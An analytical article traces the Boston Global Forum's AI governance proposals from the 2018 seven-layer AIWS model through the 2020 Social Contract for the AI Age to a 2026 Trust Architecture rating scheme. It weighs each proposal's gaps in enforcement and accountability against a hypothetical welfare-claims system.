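# The Boston Global Forum's Social Contract for the AI Age and AI World Society model

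## The Boston Global Forum and its seven-layer model, 2017–2019

The Boston Global Forum, a think tank in Boston, Massachusetts, has published two proposals for governing artificial intelligence: the AI World Society (AIWS) model of 2018 and the Social Contract for the AI Age of 2020. The model divides AI governance into seven layers, from a charter to commercial products. In political thought, a social contract is an agreement, real or imagined, by which the members of a society accept common rules in return for the benefits of cooperation. *Social Contract for the AI Age* applies that eighteenth-century idea to AI, big data and the Internet of Things. Most of the record comes from the Forum and its partners, so it is better evidence of what they proposed than of what resulted.

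Michael Dukakis founded the Forum in 2012 with Nguyen Anh Tuan and two Harvard professors, Thomas Patterson and John Quelch, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute. Dukakis served three terms as governor of Massachusetts and was the Democratic nominee for US president in 1988. Nguyen, the Forum's chief executive, founded VietNet, Vietnam's first internet provider to use the TCP/IP protocols, and held a Harvard fellowship in 2007 to study the country's electronic media, according to the institute's *Nguyen Anh Tuan*.

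The Michael Dukakis Institute for Leadership and Innovation, an offshoot of the Forum, dates from 2015 and works mainly on cybersecurity and AI, according to a press release from the Michael Dukakis Institute (2018). Dukakis chaired both bodies and Nguyen ran both, so neither body's endorsement of the other is independent. Their main outside partner was Club de Madrid, an association of democratic former heads of state and government. Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga, a former Latvian president who led the club until 2019, co-chaired AIWS activities with Dukakis.

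The Forum and the institute date AIWS to 22 November 2017. In *The AIWS 7-Layer Model to Build Next Generation Democracy*, Dukakis, Choucri and colleagues (2018) describe it as a set of values, concepts and protocols for standards and norms. The press sometimes took it for an organisation. A photo caption in the Daily Hampshire Gazette, for example, introduced Dukakis as a co-founder of "the Boston-based Artificial Intelligence World Society". The phrase "Next Generation Democracy" in the paper's title is the name of a Club de Madrid programme.

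Dukakis and seven co-authors presented the model on 25 April 2018 at the BGF-G7 Summit. The Forum, not the G7 (the group of seven large industrial democracies), convened the event. It held a conference each year and addressed a report to the G7 governments before their official summit. The 2018 agenda scheduled the whole event for one morning (Boston Global Forum, 2018). The consul general of Canada, which hosted the G7 that year, spoke for twenty minutes before Dukakis presented the report. An hour of discussion followed later in the morning, and the Forum then gave an award to Ángel Gurría, the secretary-general of the OECD.

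### The seven layers

To judge how much each layer would do, suppose a welfare agency buys software that reads benefit claims and approves, reduces or refuses them.

Layer 1 is the charter. Dukakis and colleagues define an "AI society" that consists of every object with the characteristics of artificial intelligence, and they call each such object an AI Citizen. The word suggests rights, but the charter gives AI Citizens only duties, and it requires humans to manage and supervise them. There are four rules:

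1. An AI Citizen may not threaten or put at risk the health, safety, dignity or freedom of any human.
2. It may not act against the law or the social norms of the society in which it operates.
3. Its design and performance must be transparent enough to expose its behaviour and to ensure that it will not endanger humans or other AI Citizens, or break laws and norms.
4. Its performance must meet basic standards of auditability, and it must undergo regular audits.

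The claims software is an AI Citizen, and two of the rules would constrain it. It would break the second if it refused people whom the law entitles to payment, and the fourth if it kept no record from which an auditor could reconstruct a refusal. The first rule is much harder to apply. Any system that handles thousands of claims will wrongly refuse some of them, and a wrongful refusal can endanger a poor claimant's health. Read literally, the rule would fail all claims software and any human caseworker. The charter sets no tolerable rate of error. It also does not rank the rules for cases where they conflict, as they would if a government passed a law ordering the software to cut off its political opponents.

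Layer 2 covers ethics. AI Citizens must be honest, open and transparent, put people at the centre, respect dignity, privacy and the natural environment, and foster tolerance. They must also serve only individuals, groups and governments "that are themselves ethical". This last condition is the most unusual because it concerns the user of the machine. An agency of an unethical government could not run the claims software, however well it worked. Layer 2 does not specify who decides which governments qualify, or which of a claimant's records the software may search. For detail, it refers to the ethics codes of the United Nations and UNESCO and to good practice at bodies such as IBM and the engineering association IEEE. UNESCO's member states did not adopt a recommendation on the ethics of AI until November 2021, so the 2018 reference could only be to more general codes.

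Layer 3, on standards, covers data governance, accountability and the duties of everyone involved in creating AI. It assigns the writing of these standards to a new AIWS Standards and Practice Committee. Governments, companies and universities are to work with the committee and remain "ultimately responsible for achieving ethical AI". The layer should specify numbers such as how often an agency must audit its software and how many wrongful refusals are too many, but it does not yet contain any standards.

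Layer 4 concerns national and international law. AIWS would advise political leaders, who would turn the first three layers into legislation before the technology advances too far for them to keep up. This could be the most important layer for a claimant, since only a legislature can create a right to notice, to reasons and to an appeal. In the 2018 text, Dukakis and colleagues propose none of these rights and draft no other provisions.

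The request in Layer 5, on international agreements, is much more specific. It calls for the leaders of all G7 nations to sign an agreement prohibiting autonomous AI weapons and restricting AI to peaceful purposes. The stated reason is that a single state or group could pose a serious threat by using AI maliciously, so rules without global consensus would leave a gap. This argument is reasonable for weapons, but it has little bearing on welfare software, which is already peaceful and whose mistakes affect people inside one country.

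Layer 6 is narrower than its title, public services and policymaking, which would seem to cover the claims software. In this layer, AI is to give political leaders evaluations, data and suggestions, while humans keep the functions of leadership. The examples are GROW360 in Japan and SAM, a New Zealand project billed as the world's first AI politician, whose co-founder Walter Langelaar spoke at the conference. The authors do not say that software should likewise only advise a caseworker. That could be inferred, but a minister taking advice on policy is in a different position from a clerk with four hundred machine-made refusals to sign.

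Layer 7 covers business, including the company that sold the agency its software. AIWS would work with the private sector on best practices to keep products such as driverless cars, smart home assistants and social media free from "misuse, error, or loss of control". The model includes no terms for a purchase contract and no rule on whether the vendor or the agency pays for a mistake.

Some of these boundaries were recent. In an outline that the Michael Dukakis Institute posted before the conference, Layer 3 was a "tech layer" that included the accountability of algorithms and the management of IT experts, and Layer 5 was a "policy layer". Layer 6 covered transport, healthcare, education and the justice system, with no mention of political leaders. The claims software would have fitted that version better. The outline also looks much like the seven-layer OSI model, the standard textbook model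 of computer networks, which also has an "application layer" at the top. In a network, each layer relies on the one beneath it. The AIWS layers do this only up to Layer 5. The laws of Layer 4 are meant to apply Layers 1 to 3, and the treaties of Layer 5 are meant to spread the results, but nothing in Layers 6 and 7 depends on a particular rule from a lower layer.

The agency could act on a few parts of the model. It must obey the law and keep the software open to audit, and it could not blame the machine for a wrongful refusal, because the whole model assumes that humans are ultimately accountable for AI. Nearly everything else is a heading under which somebody would have to write a rule. The paper acknowledged part of this, calling the model "aspirational and even idealistic" because the world is chaotic and its values conflict. In the next sentence, though, it said that the model "provides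 a baseline" for guiding the development of AI. Outside the charter, the model contains very little that a system could be measured against. It is easier to defend as an outline for a programme of work, and it did come with such a programme.

### The plan for 2020

Dukakis and colleagues planned for all seven layers to be complete by 20 February 2020, less than two years after the conference. The finished model would have six "applications and users": an AIWS International Court, an AIWS University, AIWS Healthcare, AIWS Public Transportation, AIWS Policy Makers and AIWS Political Leaders. Dukakis and colleagues did not explain which cases the court would try or which states would accept its judgments. The Standards and Practice Committee was to collect information on threats from AI, take part in audits, publish an index and reports, and seek a joint declaration by AI experts that they would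 not work on AI weapons. It was also to work with the UN towards an "AI Peace Treaty" modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons.

Parts of this happened. The committee was formed and recruited new members, and the Michael Dukakis Institute announced the economist Jason Furman as one of them. In December 2018 ten authors, most of them from the Forum's circle, produced a report on AI ethics that included a design for an index of governments. Nguyen (2021) later reprinted the report in *Remaking the World*. The index would grade countries, including the G7 members, Russia, China and India, on transparency, regulation, promotion of beneficial AI and implementation. The reprinted report has twelve criteria, some of them unfinished, and no scores. The ninth criterion, headed "Core ethical values", consists of a question: "What are the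 core ethical values of AI to be?"

It is doubtful that anyone completed the seven layers. Nguyen reprinted the 2018 model in the 2021 book with the promise to finish by February 2020 still in the future tense, more than a year after that date. The Forum's page on a later project, *Artificial Intelligence World Society*, still lists "concepts and principles for the 7-layer AIWS" among the things to establish. The Forum announced a lecture by Patterson for an AIWS Leadership Master Program in 2021 and 2022, but a leadership programme falls short of a university. It is unclear whether work on the court ever began.

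No AI peace treaty exists, although Dukakis kept pressing for something like one. In August 2018, he told the Associated Press that the UN should set up a body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (Flood, 2018, *Former US Presidential candidate*). In January 2021, the Forum began a campaign for an AI International Accord with a similar aim.

### AI-Government and the 2019 paper

The most developed part of the programme was a companion idea, AI-Government, which the Forum announced on 25 June 2018. Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) contrast it with e-government in *The concept of AI-government*. E-government uses information technology to make public agencies work better, while AI-Government would also use AI to help make decisions, including those about how well public officials perform. The Michael Dukakis Institute called the idea Nguyen's "brainchild".

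Its core is a National Decision Making and Data Center. Every ministry, province, city, village and school would send data to the centre, which would store and analyse them, run automated public services and supply an "objective basis" for evaluating programmes and officials. Humans would still govern, with guidance and information from the centre. The fullest account is *AI World Society and AI-Government* (Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018), a paper for a symposium in St Petersburg that October. It places the centre in the office of the president or prime minister. The services it lists include AI hospitals and schools for remote and mountainous areas, a system for collecting and monitoring revenue, and another for "targeting, allocation, and monitoring" of public housing, which closely resembles the welfare software described above.

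That design would give a head of government detailed data on the whole population and a system for grading subordinates. The October paper's list of tasks includes nothing on privacy or a right of appeal, but it does include collecting data from "levels of governments, Party Office, National Assembly". A party office that reports to the state alongside the legislature is a feature of a one-party system such as Vietnam's, and it is out of place in a component of a model for next-generation democracy. The paper does not specify a country.

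The version that the Forum addressed to the G7 a year after the first report, *AIWS-G7 Summit Initiative 2019*, was considerably better on this point. Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) presented it at Harvard on 25 April 2019. France was the G7 host, and its consul general in Boston received a copy (Boston Global Forum, *AIWS-G7 Summit Initiative submitted to the French Government*, 2019). The full text, which Nguyen reprinted, omits the party office and the sentence that placed the data centre in the leader's office. The new tasks include rules on personal data and privacy, a right to a human decision for anyone appealing against an automated one, and a right to a full explanation of how the automated program works and what it is for. An audit and competence centre would check compliance on demand and give technical help to courts and legislators.

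These rules, which the seven layers lacked, let a claimant refused by the software demand that an official review the case, and they provided an auditor to carry out the audits that the charter required. The change probably came from a new co-author, Paul Nemitz of the European Commission's justice department, since European data protection law already gave people a qualified right to human intervention in automated decisions. The rules did not specify how quickly the official must answer or whether the refused benefit continues in the meantime.

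One of the 2019 paper's two other parts was an index of progress towards AI-Government, with factors such as transparency, compliance, non-discrimination and universality. The authors intended to weight the factors by importance but gave no weights. The other part was called AI-Citizen. The 2018 charter had used that term for a machine, but the 2019 paper used it, without comment, for a human being with a lawful home and job in a country and respect for the values of the United Nations. Taken literally, the new definition excludes anyone without a job, including many welfare claimants.

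These human AI-citizens would have a support centre with unbiased information to help them make their own decisions, and a channel called AI-Citizen Voice through which they could organise themselves and judge the government's performance. A third system, Social Value Reward, would record their contributions to society on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Civic organisations would give out the rewards. Governments could not add data to the system or read it, and nobody could use it to punish people. The paper contrasted it with China's social credit system, which it called a mechanism of state control. Keeping the state out removes the most obvious danger, but someone would still have to choose the organisations that decide what counts as a contribution, and the paper has no procedure for that. It did not treat the system as an early priority.

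Patterson presented the paper at the AI World Government conference in Washington in June 2019. According to the Boston Global Forum, he told the audience that the Forum had begun to discuss another document, a new social contract for a society of AI, data and the internet.

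## The Social Contract of 2020: drafting, provisions and enforcement

The Forum held its first conference on the new contract at the Harvard Faculty Club on 23 September 2019. According to *The first conference of the Social Contract for the AI Age*, the concepts were presented by Alex Pentland, director of Connection Science, a data research initiative at MIT. In his slides *Social Contract 2020*, Pentland (2019) placed data alongside labour and capital as a foundation of society and proposed tracking and auditing data continuously, like money.

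A month later the Forum took an outline to a Club de Madrid conference. Nguyen and Pentland (2019), in *AI World Society Social Contract 2020 as Framework for Peace and Security*, argued that a social contract is based on the rules a rational person would accept without knowing whether they would hold power or be subject to it. That idea shaped democratic constitutions, and the industrial age added public schooling, health care and income security. They thought digital technology called for another revision because it gave governments and companies new means of control, such as facial recognition in China and the use of personal data by Facebook and Google. They named five centres of power that should check one another: governments, citizens, firms, civil society organisations and AI assistants. The Forum and Connection Science would draft the contract over the following year.

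Nazli Choucri, a political scientist at MIT, wrote a draft dated 21 January 2020 in Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Social Contract 2020 contributes principles*. Choucri (2020) also published it on the website of United Nations Academic Impact, a UN programme for universities. The draft was more cautious than the two later versions. Choucri warned of "the potential for a total loss of human control" and put a precautionary principle first, under which innovators should explore the unknown with care. The draft also put the UN in charge of a universal digital currency. Neither later version contains the warning, the principle or the currency.

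Version 1.0 appeared on 5 May 2020. One of its seven authors, Nghia Trong Pham, was deputy head of the law department at Vietnam's National Assembly Office, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Framework For Social Contract 2020* (2020). Pham is not among the ten signatories of the final version of 9 September, but the other six authors are: Dukakis, Nguyen, Patterson, Pentland, Choucri and the Harvard psychiatrist David Silbersweig. The four new signatories are Vīķe-Freiberga; Vint Cerf, a Google executive and co-designer of the internet's basic protocols; Zlatko Lagumdžija, a former prime minister of Bosnia and Herzegovina; and Marc Rotenberg, who directed the Center for AI and Digital Policy at the Dukakis Institute. The document lists an affiliation beside each name but does not commit Google, MIT or Harvard to anything.

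A comparison of the text by Choucri, Dukakis and colleagues (2020), in *Framework for Social Contract 2020*, with the final *Social Contract for the AI Age* shows these main changes:

| Subject | Version 1.0, May 2020 | Final version, September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Four | Six |
| First members of the alliance | US, Canada, UK, Germany, France, India, Australia, Japan | None named |
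| Speech offences | Disinformation | Disinformation and online hate |
| Due process and fair trial | Absent | A right for everyone |
| Civil society groups | Must comply with common norms | Must promote common norms |
| Data cooperatives | Absent | Civil society should enable them |
| AIWS City | Absent | Part of the implementation plan |

Most of the changes add rights or remove awkward details, but the change for civil society is a loss. In 2019 Nguyen and Pentland wanted civil society groups to face penalties for breaking the rules they would monitor. By September 2020 even the duty to comply had gone, leaving civil society as the only human power centre without explicit obligations about its own conduct.

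### Principles and power centres

The final version has six principles:

1. AI must respect fundamental human rights, such as dignity, the rule of law and privacy.
2. People must consider AI systems from the perspective of many stakeholders, for the individual and for society as a whole.
3. The contract is a basis for sustainable, inclusive development, a "people-centered economy" and a trustworthy system of AI, data and the internet.
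4. The contract should be transparent and accountable, and policy should rest on trustworthy data.
5. Communities must have control over their data.
6. Data literacy and open, trustworthy information are the basis of an intelligent, thoughtful society.

Only the first principle directly limits what an AI system may do. The fourth recommends using the metrics of the UN Sustainable Development Goals and the World Economic Forum's metrics for environmental, social and governance performance. The journalist Jaura reported in *On Way to A Transatlantic Alliance on Digital Governance* in October 2020 that Pentland valued the UN metrics because every nation had agreed to them. But the UN metrics track outcomes such as health and education, so a country could score well on them even if its welfare software treated claimants unfairly.

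Club de Madrid, the Forum's partner, objected to the second principle in *Transatlantic Approaches on Digital Governance*, a concept note for the debate on the contract. The club observed that most private participants in multi-stakeholder bodies pursue private interests and are not accountable to the public. It still thought that governments had to involve technology companies, which have the money and the expertise. The contract is meant to balance the power of its five parties but has no rule on how much say each one gets.

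The contract gives individuals the longest list of rights. They may see and control their data, manage it alone or collectively, and withhold it from businesses. They have no equivalent right to withhold it from governments, to which they owe taxes and "critical personal information" of the kind a census collects. They may visit any website and speak freely online, and they have rights to a secure digital identity, education about AI, political participation, a fair trial and a remedy for injustice. In return, they must not hack, spread disinformation or engage in online hate. If a machine refused someone welfare, that person could invoke due process, but the contract does not include the right to a human decision that the Forum's 2019 paper on AI-Government proposed.

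The Social Contract requires governments to use AI in a way that is easy to audit, but it does not name an auditor. They must also pass laws to make AI benefit society, provide a safety net, and ensure that communities can take control of their data. Civil society organisations must monitor both governments and firms, but the Social Contract gives them no specific power to inspect either's systems.

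The contract requires businesses to allow independent audits of their transparency, fairness, accountability and cybersecurity. They must adopt common standards and rules on data ownership, with penalties for noncompliance. They must also use AI to share wealth with individuals and communities, but the contract does not specify how much.

Data cooperatives are the most practical idea in the final version, which defines them as the voluntary pooling of personal data by individuals for the benefit of their group or community. One patient's records are of little use to a drug company, and one patient has little power to set terms. If ten thousand patients pool their records in an organisation they own, they can vote on who may study the records, negotiate a price and turn away companies they distrust. Nguyen and Pentland compared this to the way people won labour and financial rights through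 unions and credit unions. According to *Data Cooperatives* (2025), such an organisation has a fiduciary duty to act in its members' interest.

*From Community Network to Community Data* (2025) cites a working example, MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative in which people control their own health data. The paper also warns that engagement and control become harder to maintain as a cooperative grows. This is a serious problem because a cooperative's bargaining power comes from its size. The contract also leaves out people who never joined. For example, a member who contributes a genome discloses a good deal about their brothers and sisters.

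The contract requires AI assistants, the fifth power centre, to support their users, serve the broad interests of society and engage with the other centres in "mutual support and supervision". It calls for communities of users to govern the assistants, but does not define an assistant or a community. If a bank's customers were the community for its chatbot, they would need a way to vote on its behaviour, and the bank would have to obey them. The customers might also want something that harms everyone else, and supervision by the other power centres would then be the only safeguard.

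Listing a product as a party to a contract is odd, since a product cannot agree to anything. Nguyen and Pentland's reason, given in 2019, was that automated systems are a source of power in their own right. They wanted assistants to be built to preset standards and designed so that others could check whether they complied. These requirements would have constrained developers, but neither 2020 version kept them.

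### TCP/IP and Supply Chain 2020

*The Social Contract 2020 is TCP/IP for political and social connection* (Boston Global Forum, 2020) reports that Choucri compared the contract to TCP/IP at a roundtable in May 2020. The comparison also appears in the contract's final version. TCP/IP is the set of protocols computers use to exchange data on the internet. Two machines that address and format their data in the same way can communicate even if they have nothing else in common. Similarly, governments, companies and institutions with different systems could deal with one another by following common norms.

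The comparison with TCP/IP explains the Social Contract's ambition well but doesn't hold for compliance. A computer must follow TCP/IP to use the internet, so the protocol needs no separate enforcement, whereas a government that ignores the Social Contract can still trade, sign treaties and buy AI. TCP/IP also requires no shared values, so dictatorships use it as easily as democracies do.

The trade provisions are the only part of the contract that could shut out those who don't uphold it. Companies are to receive incentives to do business only with companies and countries that uphold the contract and endorse "Supply Chain 2020". Both versions call this a new global supply chain but do not specify which goods it covers, who belongs to it or how a country would endorse it. Nguyen told Jaura only that the alliance of democracies would set it up and maintain it.

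### How enforcement would work

The Social Contract calls for a code of ethics for AI developers and users, and a system to monitor and evaluate governments, companies and individuals. It also calls for recognition from the UN, governments and companies. A UN convention would oblige "governments and others" to follow international rules, and a specialised UN agency would deal with AI. The Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance would be "the global authority to enforce" the contract. The last item in the plan is AIWS City, a virtual city built on the contract's standards, which would demonstrate the rules more than enforce them.

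A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would clearly break the contract if it turned away an auditor who wanted to check whether the rankings disadvantage women. The contract requires companies to enable independent audits for fairness, but it does not specify who may demand an audit, who pays for it, or whether the auditor may examine the model and its training data. The penalties for businesses appear in a separate clause on common standards and data ownership, so it is unclear whether they apply to a refused audit.

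A civil society group could publicise the refusal, and the monitoring system could rate the company poorly. Nguyen told Jaura that "fact-based reports" would identify offenders publicly. Publicity might hurt a well-known brand, but few job applicants know who made the software that rejected them. Other companies would have an incentive to stop buying it, although the contract does not specify how large the incentive would be or who would provide it. If the company's home country had joined the UN convention, its government might have to act. Otherwise, the case would presumably go to the Alliance, which has no stated power to fine, sanction or try anyone. This sequence is a reconstruction, because the contract lists the instruments without connecting them.

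A national law could settle most of these questions, and Nguyen and Pentland asked for one in 2019. They wanted governments to "facilitate and require" independent audits of automated decision systems. The final version of the Social Contract makes companies responsible for the audits but does not require governments to enforce this.

Nguyen told Jaura that the Alliance would consist of democratic governments, companies in democratic countries and "intellectual societies", and that it would create and enforce international laws and set up global courts. These powers are broad for one body, but an undated outline from the Michael Dukakis Institute offers some protection, with a Monitoring and Judging Board and an "AI Assist Coop" to check the executive and industry branches. The outline also sorts countries into three groups. The first includes the eight founders from version 1.0 and the European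 Union. The third includes Hungary and Singapore, although many observers dispute that either is a full democracy.

Monitoring was the easiest part to start. Choucri, Nguyen and Rotenberg planned an index in a policy brief for the Riga Conference (2020). They considered it "too difficult and unrealistic" to measure every provision, so they chose about a dozen questions for the 25 largest economies. They also warned that a country may endorse a rule without following it. The first edition covered 30 countries, according to Boston Global Forum's *The AI Social Contract Index* (2020). It did not rank companies or individuals.

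### Conflicts within the text

The norms are universal, but an alliance of democracies is to enforce them. The Alliance was also planned with China in mind as an opponent. Boston Global Forum's *Concept Notes for the Democratic Alliance on Digital Governance Conference* (2020) announced a panel on the risk that China would undermine democracy around the world. China would have little reason to accept the Alliance's judgments, and the norms can't be called a contract if they are enforced on states that never agreed to them.

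Choucri and her co-authors give the best reply in the Riga Conference brief, which describes a social contract as a consensus that comes before formal law and does not rely on force. Each country would adopt it in its own way. Democracies could then start with the countries willing to join and leave the UN convention open to everyone. This is a sensible way to spread norms, but it gives up the claim to global enforcement. The Alliance would also have trouble with its own members. The contract guarantees access to any website "without restriction", but India, which appears on every list of founders, was still restricting mobile internet speeds in most of Kashmir in September 2020.

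The contract also guarantees free expression online while prohibiting disinformation and online hate. It defines neither offence and names nobody to decide what is false, so a government could punish a critic for disinformation and cite the contract as authority. The two rules are compatible if the state may punish a speaker after a fair trial but may not block a website, and the right to due process in the final version supports that reading. This would protect readers from censorship, but speakers would still depend on how their own courts defined the offence.

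The contract's provisions on rewards and monitoring could together produce something close to the Chinese social credit system that the Forum had criticised a year earlier. Governments are to create incentives for citizens to use AI in ways that benefit society, for example by recognising a person's good work as "value" to exchange for money, products or services. Another clause calls for individuals to be monitored and evaluated. The Forum's best answer to this concern is its 2019 design for Social Value Reward, which denied governments access to the records and ruled out punishment. However, the contract contains neither safeguard, and the Riga Conference brief said individuals should expect penalties for noncompliance.

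The contract has no provisions on catastrophic risk or on testing highly capable models before their release. An audit for fairness or cybersecurity might not reveal whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control. Choucri's warning in January 2020 shows that at least one signatory was familiar with the idea of losing control. Her precautionary principle could have led to a rule on testing, although she described it as a way to support innovation, not a push for regulation.

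### The Policy Lab of September 2020

Club de Madrid and the Forum had planned to debate the contract in Boston in April 2020, but the pandemic delayed the event. They held it online as a "Policy Lab" on 16–18 September, a week after the date of the final version, so criticism came too late to change that text. Patterson presented the contract on the first day, according to Boston Global Forum's *The Social Contract for the Age AI was officially launched* (2020). The programme in Club de Madrid's *Transatlantic Approaches on Digital Governance* (2020) shows that all ten signatories took part as speakers or moderators. A Vietnamese company, Tram Huong Khanh Hoa, sponsored the event, and its chairman described a planned "innovation village" in Nha Trang at the opening session.

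The other speakers included the former prime ministers Kim Campbell of Canada, Alexander Stubb and Esko Aho of Finland, and Jan Peter Balkenende of the Netherlands. Manuel Muñiz, a secretary of state in Spain's foreign ministry, gave a keynote on taxing technology companies, challenging monopolies and protecting privacy. Andrew Wyckoff of the OECD described AI principles that all 37 member countries had adopted, and Peggy Valcke reported that a Council of Europe committee had considered a protocol on AI and human rights.

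In the final report, the concluding session called on the club's members and world leaders to "support, endorse and work for the implementation" of the contract. Club de Madrid also backed AIWS City, the planned index and a UN convention on AI. The report is vaguer about enforcement. It calls on governments to promote the Democratic Alliance, but does not repeat that the alliance should be the global enforcer or mention the UN agency. Club de Madrid is an association of former leaders, who could not commit their countries to the contract.

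Two participants in the 2019 Harvard conference raised the problem of enforcement. Nam Pham, an assistant secretary in the Massachusetts government, told the Policy Lab that the contract had to be enforceable for "places and people who do not share our values". He called for more creative mechanisms and suggested that AI platforms could give people at risk a voice in policy. Nemitz considered enforcement the core question. He called global enforcement through the UN a "noble hope" worth working for, but pointed out that there are very few historical examples of it.

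Nemitz was blunter at a Forum debate on global AI law in December 2021. In *Paul Nemitz speaking at the Boston Global Forum*, Nemitz (2021) argued that the scarcest resource was now the willingness to agree on rules, at home and internationally, and no longer a great idea or an academic paper. Without that willingness, he saw a danger of "gesture politics, in which words sound great, but actions are meagre".

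## What the authors built on the contract, 2020–2026

When Nemitz warned of gesture politics in December 2021, the Forum already had a framework for an international accord on AI and an alliance to campaign for it, both intended to lead to binding rules. Nemitz was one of the alliance's coordinators.

Choucri wrote the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence International Accord*, which proposes a "multi-stakeholder, consensus-based international agreement" on how people develop and use AI. Governments, businesses, civil society groups and individuals would share influence and responsibility, and all participants would have to give assurances about rights and duties. The accord would respect national authority, the Social Contract and the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. The Forum held a panel on the accord on 19 February 2021.

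The Budapest Convention binds only states. A country that ratifies it must criminalize certain acts, such as breaking into a computer, and help other members investigate them. Choucri's accord would address similar issues with a much wider set of participants, so it is less clear what would bind them. A company can't ratify a treaty or pass a criminal law. If consensus meant everyone had to agree, a company could also block a rule against its own abuses.

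Choucri proposed four steps towards a formal accord: reviewing existing legal frameworks, identifying ways to prevent abuses by governments and businesses, consolidating working norms, and building systems to respond to violations. Scholars could do most of this work, but the last step requires someone with authority over the violator. In *Framework for Global Accord on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Choucri (2022) fairly described the framework as "an initial response" to a gap in international rules. None of the steps is a negotiation between governments. The Council of Europe took that conventional route and opened an AI treaty for states to sign in September 2024.

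### From an alliance of states to a network

The Social Contract had called for a Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance with global authority to enforce it. At their second Policy Lab, on 7–9 September 2021, the Forum and Club de Madrid instead launched a Global Alliance for Digital Governance. The Forum described it as a network through which governments, companies, thinkers, "influencers" and artists could share resources, and said it "is not an organization" (*Global Alliance for Digital Governance official launched and discussed*, 2021). The Forum and AIWS would coordinate it. Seven of the eleven coordinators named at the launch had signed the Social Contract.

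The speakers at the Policy Lab argued that the world could not wait for governments to act. That is a good reason to start a network of experts and think tanks, but the contract still had no one to enforce it. Such a network can draft rules, hold conferences and lobby officials, but it cannot fine a company that refuses an audit of its hiring software or stop anyone from buying the software. An alliance of states, by contrast, can agree to keep a violator's products out of their markets or to recognise the judgments of a common court.

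The Forum also worked with United Nations Academic Impact on the UN Centennial Initiative, which looked ahead to the UN's hundredth anniversary in 2045. Nguyen's book *Remaking the World* collected the initiative's ideas, including the Social Contract and Choucri's framework. Academic Impact is a UN secretariat programme that connects universities with the UN's work, and its first chief, Ramu Damodaran, became a coordinator of the Global Alliance. A partnership with the programme gives a proposal an audience and a UN web page, but not the endorsement of any member state. Member states endorse a proposal by voting for a resolution or joining a treaty, and they have done neither for the Social Contract.

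### AIWS City and Novaland

AIWS City, the planned virtual city, was the part of the contract that the Forum could try to build without any government. People there could earn an exchangeable "AIWS Reward" for their contributions. This revived the Social Value Reward of 2019, which was a civic record. Because people can exchange the new reward, it is closer to a currency, and somebody has to decide how much of it to issue and honour it when people spend it.

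In 2020 the Forum made an agreement with Novaland, a large Vietnamese property developer, under which Novaland's resort on Vietnam's south-central coast, NovaWorld Phan Thiet, would be the physical counterpart of the virtual AIWS City. This gave Novaland a commercial interest in the project. Novaland also financially supported the programme of Club de Madrid, the Forum's main partner, so Club de Madrid's backing for the city was not an independent assessment.

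Novaland built and opened parts of the resort, including a golf course, but this does not show that a community governed by the Social Contract existed there. It is unclear whether AIWS City ever became more than a website, or whether anyone exchanged an AIWS Reward for anything. Club de Madrid planned to meet at the resort in 2023, but it is unclear whether the meeting took place. Novaland ran short of cash when Vietnam's corporate bond market froze in late 2022, missed payments to bondholders in 2023, and had to restructure $300 million of convertible bonds in 2024.

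The Forum's next projects had less to do with cities. It promoted AIWS Government 24/7 at a Tokyo event in March 2025 and also proposed it to Vietnam. The project would give leaders real-time decision support and put public services in a single hub. Weldon (2025) also listed a Boston Finance Accord for AI Governance 24/7 among the Forum's concepts.

### The Trust Architecture of 2026

The most detailed proposal since the Social Contract is the Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Trust Architecture for the AI Age* (2026), a white paper of 15 March 2026. It has three layers:

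- **Trust Standards** set out what a trustworthy AI system must do.
- **Trust Infrastructure** covers the audits, monitoring, incident reports and public dashboards that would show whether a system meets the standards.
- **The Trusted Order** is a voluntary group of countries and organisations that would recognise one another's results.

There are eight standards, and assessors would give each one three scores from 0 to 10. The design score (D) depends on whether the developer built the system correctly, the operation score (O) on how it performs in use, and the evidence score (E) on independent proof. The score for each standard is

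S = 0.25D + 0.35O + 0.40E.

The AIWS Trust Rating is the weighted sum of the eight results, multiplied by ten to give a number from 0 to 100. A system that scores 80 or more is in tier T1, "Fully Trusted". From 60 to 79 it is T2, "Conditionally Trusted", and needs a plan for improvement within 90 days. From 40 to 59 it is T3 and restricted to non-critical uses. Below 40 it is T4, and members may not deploy it within the AIWS ecosystem.

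Suppose the software that decides welfare claims gets 9 for design, operation and evidence on every standard but one, accountability and human oversight. There, design gets 8 because the agency has a good chart of who is responsible for what. But caseworkers approve almost every refusal without reading the file, so operation gets 2, and records of past incidents are patchy, so evidence gets 3. The accountability score is 0.25 × 8 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.40 × 3 = 3.9.

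| Standard | Weight | Score (0–10) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | 16% | 9.0 | 14.40 |
| Transparency and explainability | 13% | 9.0 | 11.70 |
| Accountability and human oversight | 15% | 3.9 | 5.85 |
| Privacy and data dignity | 12% | 9.0 | 10.80 |
| Security and resilience | 12% | 9.0 | 10.80 |
| Fairness, truthfulness and information integrity | 14% | 9.0 | 12.60 |
| Monitoring and continuous assurance | 10% | 9.0 | 9.00 |
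| Incident reporting, redress and learning | 8% | 9.0 | 7.20 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **82.35** |

The software is rated "Fully Trusted" even though hardly any claimant gets a real human review. The weighted sum allows this because strength in one area can make up for failure in another. No standard counts for more than 16%, so a system with full marks on seven standards and zero on the eighth still scores at least 84.

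The Forum anticipated this problem and added a minimum for high-risk uses. Safety, accountability and fairness must each score at least 7 for design, operation and evidence, or the system drops to T3 whatever its total. The rule's list of high-risk uses covers elections, emergency healthcare, judicial decisions, national security and products for children, but not welfare, so the claims software remains fully trusted. An earlier list in the white paper includes "high-impact public decisions", and the software would be restricted if the rule used that list.

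A separate doctrine, called Human-in-Command, would help the claimant more. It reserves certain decisions for people however accurate the machine is, including criminal sentences, the use of lethal force and "welfare eligibility that determines survival". The software could analyse a claim, but an official would have to enter their own decision instead of confirming the machine's, and records would have to keep the two separate. This rule is much stronger than anything in the seven-layer model or the Social Contract, because it prohibits officials from signing machine-made refusals in bulk. The European Commission's expert group on AI had already used the name in its 2019 ethics guidelines, but for a looser kind of overall control. The weakness of the Forum's version is that compliance counts towards the accountability score, which has no minimum outside the listed high-risk uses.

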